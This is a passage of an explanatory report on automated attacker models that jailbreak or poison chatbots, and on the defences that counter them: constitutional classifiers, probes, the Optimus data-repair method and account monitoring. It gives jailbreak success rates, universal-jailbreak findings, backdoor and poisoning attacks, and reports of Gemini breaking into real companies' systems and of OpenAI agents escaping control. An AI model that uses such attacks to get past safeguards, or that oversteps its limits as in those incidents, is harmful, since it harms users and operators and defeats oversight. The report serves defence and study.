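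So an organisation with enough money can apparently get the volume it needs for a light attack on a large service. Nothing about these accounts suggests that anyone wanted to make Claude abusive. Collecting replies for training is also simpler than steering a conversation, because a script can send prepared questions without adapting to the answers. Anthropic also found the accounts, so an attacker of this size can't count on staying hidden.

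### Why a campaign might go unseen

How visible a campaign would be depends on who receives the output. Anyone could read Tay's tweets, and Microsoft withdrew the chatbot within a day. A chatbot that insulted users in a busy forum would probably attract complaints just as quickly. But if an attacker model elicits abuse in a private chat, only the attacker and the operator have a record of it. A backdoor could stay hidden even in a public chatbot until someone entered the trigger.

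Seeing the toxic output also doesn't reveal who caused it. In the Epoch AI case, the organisation could watch the traffic arrive but relied on Trajectory Labs to learn which model was behind it. AWS had a complete record of its intruder's actions, timed to the millisecond, but had only modest confidence that the intruder was autonomous. It reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script couldn't have used them at all. A chatbot operator has less evidence, because both people and language models can write a plausible message.

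Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) uses data from Cequence, a security company, to describe a consumer AI agent that presented itself to a telecom company's website as an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks, its traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The release of a new browser version exposed the traffic as automated, because nearly all of it switched to the new version within 48 hours, while the company's customers took about two weeks to update.

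That agent was harmless, but attackers can escape notice too. At one consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of them had looked too normal to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence has a commercial interest in such figures, and they cover logins rather than conversations. If anything, attackers should be harder to tell from customers in conversations, because an account that chats behaves much more like a customer than one that tries thousands of stolen passwords.

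#### Operators that know and keep quiet

An operator may also discover an attack and not report it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about the AI industry, notes that Google knew in July 2026 that Gemini had broken into real companies' systems. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* got in touch. Google said the incidents hadn't warranted disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

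OpenAI has also been slow to disclose incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company stayed quiet for weeks after its agents used the wiki as a message board. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over its control of autonomous agents during tests. According to TecnoAndroid, the suit alleges that the company lost control of the agents more than 80 times.

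These companies were keeping quiet about attacks by their own models on others, which is more embarrassing than being attacked. A company whose model was attacked may be more willing to speak, as Anthropic was about distillation. But Google's reason for staying silent was that no harm was done, and that reason would apply even more strongly when an attacker model gets a chatbot to produce an insult in a private chat.

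The lack of a confirmed case may also mean that few people have tried, since there are easier ways to get abusive text. An attacker who wants to embarrass an operator has to make the output public, so that kind of campaign would be the easiest to notice.

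## Which defences work against automated attackers?

The defence with the best test results against elicitation is a separate classifier that follows the conversation and stops a reply that turns harmful. Anthropic's latest version flags about one query in 2,000 and costs little to run, but it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Toxic content gets much less protection. In laboratory tests, replacing toxic training examples with polite ones has worked better against toxicity injection than deleting them. Operators can also act against the accounts an automated attacker uses. This may work well against attackers who depend on volume, but very little testing of it has been published.

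### Safety training on whole conversations

A developer can include multi-turn attacks in safety training. Each training dialogue starts harmlessly, moves towards a forbidden goal and ends with a refusal in place of the harmful reply. The model learns to base its refusal on the whole record H, not just the last message. Attacker models can generate many such dialogues, and Rahman and colleagues published a collection made with X-Teaming for this purpose.

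It is hard to decide when a model should be trained to refuse, because refusing too early turns away people who have asked for nothing wrong, and refusing too late leaves the attacker with part of the answer. Training on known attacks also protects best against similar ones, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's prompt injections.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared safety training with added classifiers on a sample of prompts that people had written to attack a protected version of Claude. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and a model with safety training to about 14%. A classifier for users' messages lowered the rate to 2%, and a second one for the replies lowered it to 0.5%.

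This comparison understates how much safety training helps. The low rate for the model without safety training suggests that many people had changed the question so much that no model would have given a useful answer. But in a separate test, Claude's own safety training blocked only 14% of machine-made jailbreak prompts that had been chosen because they worked on a model without safety training.

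Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models much more resistant to attack. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science exam with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Panfilov and colleagues had found a much closer relationship between capability and resistance, but most of their targets were open models with no added defences.

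### Classifiers that follow the conversation

A constitutional classifier is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to recognise forbidden content. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. Another model writes training examples for each entry in many styles and languages. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and generate new examples.

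The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's messages and another for the chatbot's replies. The second makes a new estimate after every token:

p_t = probability that the complete reply is harmful, given its first t tokens

If p_t rises above a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. Users can therefore still read an answer as the chatbot writes it, and a harmful answer stops partway through.

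Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

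A revised version of the classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased compute use by 23.7%. It refused harmless questions about chemistry more often than other harmless questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that this version lowered the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

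Anthropic then held a week-long public challenge, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an advantage over real attackers, because they could see from an automatic grader which answers were detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

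#### Reading both sides together

Some attacks got past the 2025 system because its classifiers judged the message and the reply separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the classifier for users' messages with an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the reply in the context of the conversation. They found that the separate classifier for replies was then no longer needed, but the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair.

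To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so that the expensive one had to check only about a tenth of the traffic. In the final version, a *linear probe* does this first check. It costs almost nothing because it uses numbers that the chatbot has already computed while writing. If a_t stands for these internal numbers at token t, the probe calculates

score_t = w · a_t + b

where the researchers find w and b by training on labelled conversations. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough for a second check, which combines the probe's score with an external classifier's in nearly equal parts.

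For each system, people tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a serious failure when one attack answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
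| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system had only one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, but this is weak evidence that it is safer than the others. At the oldest system's rate, the expected number would be 3.7, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. This is better evidence that reading both sides helps, although the questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

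Cunningham and colleagues mention the result most relevant to automated attackers in a footnote. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. People led the attacks in the main tests, so the figures don't show how well the system would withstand a reasoning model that holds thousands of conversations.

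The final system seems to affect ordinary users little. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a service with ten million queries a day would have 5,000 flagged, some of them presumably harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation for the larger Claude Opus 4.

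Hagendorff and colleagues warned that checking replies with additional models would be expensive and impractically slow. That may be true of the three large judges in their experiment, but Anthropic's figures show that a specialised check can use little compute. The savings depend on access to the chatbot's internal activations, so a shop that rents its chatbot from another company would have to rely on that company's probe or pay for an external classifier.

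### What still gets through

AISI tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker, and it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Finding one has become harder, at least for some systems. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a known attack that extracted answers about biological misuse from one model. Doing the same with a model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

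Protection against other harms has improved much less. Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to break those against other harmful requests. He calls attack time a rough measure, but a thirtyfold difference within one model is hard to explain except by where the developer focused its effort.

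The shorter time is probably the better guide for toxic content. Davies says that people may quickly post examples of toxic output from a model its developer describes as robust, because the extra defences cover only certain requests. Insults are also harder to filter than weapons instructions. An operator can block nearly all detailed discussion of nerve agents with little effect on users, but novelists, moderators and victims of harassment have good reasons to discuss abusive language. AISI says more generally that harms with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend against.

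In 2026, AISI also broke through OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version was better.

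The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) automates some of its attacks. In a test described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a chatbot refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, but eventually gave a detailed recipe after AISI's program sent it thousands of questions and prompts. AISI has since published BPJ, an automated attack that it believes is the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. So a defence that withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people may still fail against a program. But BPJ took months of research, which few attackers could do.

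### Repairing the training data

Deleting toxic examples from the training data can leave a chatbot with only bad examples of how to respond to some inputs. Suppose the data contains 1,000 insults, each paired with an abusive answer written by the attacker, and a classifier detects 900 of these pairs. If the operator deletes them, the remaining 100 examples of how to answer an insult are all abusive. If the operator instead keeps the 900 insults and writes a polite answer to each, only 10% of the examples are abusive.

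Optimus, the defence by Cheruvu and colleagues, uses a safety-trained model, Llama 2, to find toxic pairs by asking it whether continuing the dialogue would be safe. Optimus then replaces each toxic answer with either a standard sentence or an empathetic reply that Llama 2 writes to suit the context. The chatbot trains on this repaired data first.

The last step is DPO, the method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. For a context x with a polite reply h and the original toxic reply y, training raises the difference

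log [M_new(h | x) / M_old(h | x)] − log [M_new(y | x) / M_old(y | x)]

The chatbot becomes more likely to write the polite reply and less likely to write the toxic one. The researchers hoped it would learn a general preference for politeness, which would also counteract toxic examples the classifier had missed.

They tested Optimus on BART, BlenderBot and a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Offensive replies made up 30% of the training data in one set of tests. In another, 10% of the replies were toxic in subtler ways, such as agreeing with a hateful remark, stereotyping a group or ignoring signs that a user might harm themselves. These are Llama 2's response toxicity rates for toxic inputs, with replies written to suit the context:

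| Defence | Offensive, Llama 2 as classifier | Subtle, Llama 2 as classifier | Offensive, OpenAI's classifier | Subtle, OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 59.6% | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Deletion | 28.2% | 44.1% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Replacement | 7.1% | 7.6% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Replacement and DPO (Optimus) | 1.2% | 3.2% | 15.4% | 9.7% |

After training on clean data, Llama 2's rates were 8.8% for offensive replies and 13.1% for subtle ones. Optimus brought the attacked model's rates below these, except for offensive replies with OpenAI's weaker classifier. For BART and BlenderBot, replacement alone brought the rates below those of clean training. Even without a defence, the poisoned chatbots hardly ever gave toxic replies to harmless inputs.

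Cheruvu and colleagues claim that Optimus can tolerate a classifier that misses 85% of one kind of toxic example. The claim holds for two of the three subtle kinds, for which the overall toxicity rate stayed at or below 13.6%. But the rate was 46% when the classifier missed 85% of the replies that agreed with hateful remarks, the most common kind. Optimus therefore depends less on its classifier than a filter does, but it still needs a classifier that recognises the main kind of abuse.

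#### Attackers who know about Optimus

The researchers also tried several adaptive attackers. One altered its toxic examples to fool a classifier like Llama 2, but the changes hardly affected detection, so this was a weak test. A stronger attacker had full access to the classifier and made it miss far more toxic examples, but Optimus still lowered the toxicity rate from 47.3% to 7.9%.

The most successful attacker against Optimus got Llama 2 to write toxic replacement replies in 10.54% of cases, so the defence itself added poison to the training data. The final toxicity rate was 17.3%, compared with 50.06% without Optimus and 13.1% after training on clean data. This attacker had full access to the operator's model, which an ordinary chatbot user would not have.

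Cheruvu and colleagues then reran the adaptive attacks by Weeks and colleagues on DD-BART, using the original code and data:

| Defence | General attack, harmless inputs | General attack, toxic inputs | Backdoor, inputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.76% | 54.78% | 62.18% |
| Two-stage filter from 2023 | 1.70% | 18.08% | 15.56% |
| Optimus | 0.02% | 0.64% | 0.04% |

Optimus did far better than the earlier filter, but these attackers had adapted to toxicity classifiers in general, not to Optimus specifically. The measured rates of toxic replies may also be somewhat too low, because the classifier that judged replies in the Llama 2 tests detected only about 60% of the toxic ones.

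Preparing Llama 2 with Optimus took 2.49 hours on two data-centre processors instead of 1.22, not counting the time to write the replacement replies. The chatbot also became somewhat worse at predicting real replies from the harmless part of the data, although an automatic measure of coherence hardly changed. The researchers didn't ask people whether they liked talking to the repaired chatbot. They also didn't try to preserve the safety training that a model had before fine-tuning, so a chatbot could end up polite but easier to jailbreak.

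### Watching accounts instead of messages

An operator that trains on user conversations can also try to identify malicious users. Researchers at Meta studied this in 2022 for chatbots that learn from both helpful people and trolls. Methods that judge a user by many messages generally worked better than methods that judge each message separately.

The classifier that Weeks and colleagues used found 65.9% of toxic replies. If it misses messages independently, the chance that it misses all five toxic messages from one user is 0.341^5, or 0.5%. If it detects even one, the operator can leave everything that user wrote out of the training data. An adaptive attacker does better, because messages altered in the same way are likely to escape detection together. An attacker can also open a new account for each conversation, so that the operator has few messages from each account to judge.

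An operator can detect automated elicitation by counting the refusals each account receives. In the main experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, the targets refused Gemini 2.5 Flash less often than any other attacker, but still in about 13% of their replies. Suppose an ordinary user gets one refusal in 200 messages, and the operator reviews any account with at least five refusals in its first 40 messages. If refusals are independent, this rule would flag the attacker 59% of the time after four conversations, and an ordinary user about twice in a million.

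Real refusals are not independent. A chemistry student or a crime writer may get several in an afternoon, so the rule would flag more innocent people than the calculation suggests. A person should therefore review the account before the operator closes it. The rule's advantage still grows with the number of messages, because a single refusal is weak evidence about any user, but an attacker who keeps trying will keep getting refused.

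AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own automated attack, BPJ. It found that defences which judge one interaction at a time have difficulty stopping the attack, and it recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. AISI developed BPJ on accounts exempt from bans. Ordinary accounts would probably have been closed after repeated flags. Anthropic likewise says that in a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, which it did not do in the public challenge.

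Closing accounts only helps if new ones are hard to get. Anthropic's final system had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. If an account lasts 40 messages, an attacker who needs that many attempts would use up nearly 5,000 accounts. That would stop most individuals, but not necessarily an organisation like those Anthropic accused of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's replies.

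Operators have three obvious ways to make this harder, and each has a cost to honest users:

- Rate limits slow an attacker down but also restrict people who use a chatbot heavily for work. They do little against an attacker who spreads a few normal-looking conversations over many accounts.
- Identity checks make each account more expensive. They also take away anonymity, which matters to people who ask a chatbot about their health or their employer, and exclude people without the right documents.
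- Links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, network address or pattern of activity, let an operator close a whole group at once. But everyone at a university may share a network address.

Outsiders can't tell whether account measures stop most automated conversational attacks or only careless ones. Published experiments generally give the attacker a fixed number of tries and never close its account, so their success rates don't reflect this defence. Operators also have good reason not to reveal what they look for, because an attacker could use the information to stay below the threshold for detection.

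### Models that refuse to attack

Developers could also train their models to refuse the attacker's role. Hagendorff and colleagues call for this as well as for making target models more resistant. When DeepSeek-R1 refused to continue as the attacker, it was typically too late, because the target had already written the harmful reply. A refusal helps only if it comes before that reply, ideally when the model receives its instructions.

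A model trained to refuse to attack other chatbots has to distinguish attackers from people with similar but legitimate requests. A red team needs a model that will attack, and a teacher may want one to play a manipulative caller in a fraud-awareness course. A developer could give verified red teams a less restricted model. Someone with bad intentions could get around the training by dividing the attack into harmless-looking requests, the same tactic an attacker uses on a target chatbot. Nobody appears to have published a test of how reliably models trained this way refuse.

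Open models limit the effect of any such training, since anyone with a copy of one can remove its refusals and, as AISI notes, switch off any monitoring around it. Even if every closed model refused to attack other chatbots, attackers could still use the best open models.

AISI sees some promise in removing dangerous material from a model's training data, so that attackers have less harmful ability to unlock. This might work for a narrow subject like virology, but it is much less likely to keep a model from learning to attack chatbots, because that takes skills such as planning, writing and persuasion, which people also want in an assistant.

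### Finding faults first

Developers can use attacker models to improve defences. Sharma and colleagues gave descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to a model without safety training and had it write new attacks, including multi-turn conversations. They used the results to train their classifiers. This extends the method of Perez and colleagues, which found faults in a chatbot, to producing examples for the chatbot's filter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving the training data further with more automated red teaming.

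Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in 2025, uses the same arrangement of attacker, target and judge to test for a wider range of faults, including deception as well as help with harmful requests. A researcher describes a situation, and an auditor model creates it in conversation with the target, playing the user and simulating any software the target tries to use. A judge then scores the transcripts so the researcher can concentrate on the worst ones. Petri finds problems but does not block anything by itself.

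Outside testers can find faults that a company's own attackers miss. AISI shares the weaknesses it discovers with developers, and Davies describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix several. He expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. Test results therefore go out of date even if the chatbot hasn't changed, and developers have to repeat the tests with new attackers.

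### What researchers should publish

Hagendorff and colleagues did not publish their dialogues or their attacker's instructions, which they share only on request. They had good reason, because the instructions would spare someone planning an attack most of the skilled work. But withholding this material also makes it harder for other researchers to check the attack or test new defences against it.

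Defenders also have to choose how much to publish. Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of their classifiers for security reasons. AISI described BPJ publicly, as part of what it calls a responsible disclosure process, because the attack matters to anyone who runs a similar defence. Disclosure lets those operators look for the attack.

Weeks and colleagues released their code and data but not the toxic chatbots they had trained. With this release, Cheruvu and colleagues could later test a new defence, Optimus, against the original attacks. Withholding the chatbots probably gives only modest protection, because they were versions of BART, a small and freely available model, and someone with the published code could train a similar one. Withholding would matter more for a capable attacker model that took a lot of computing power to train, because most people could not rebuild it from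 the code alone.
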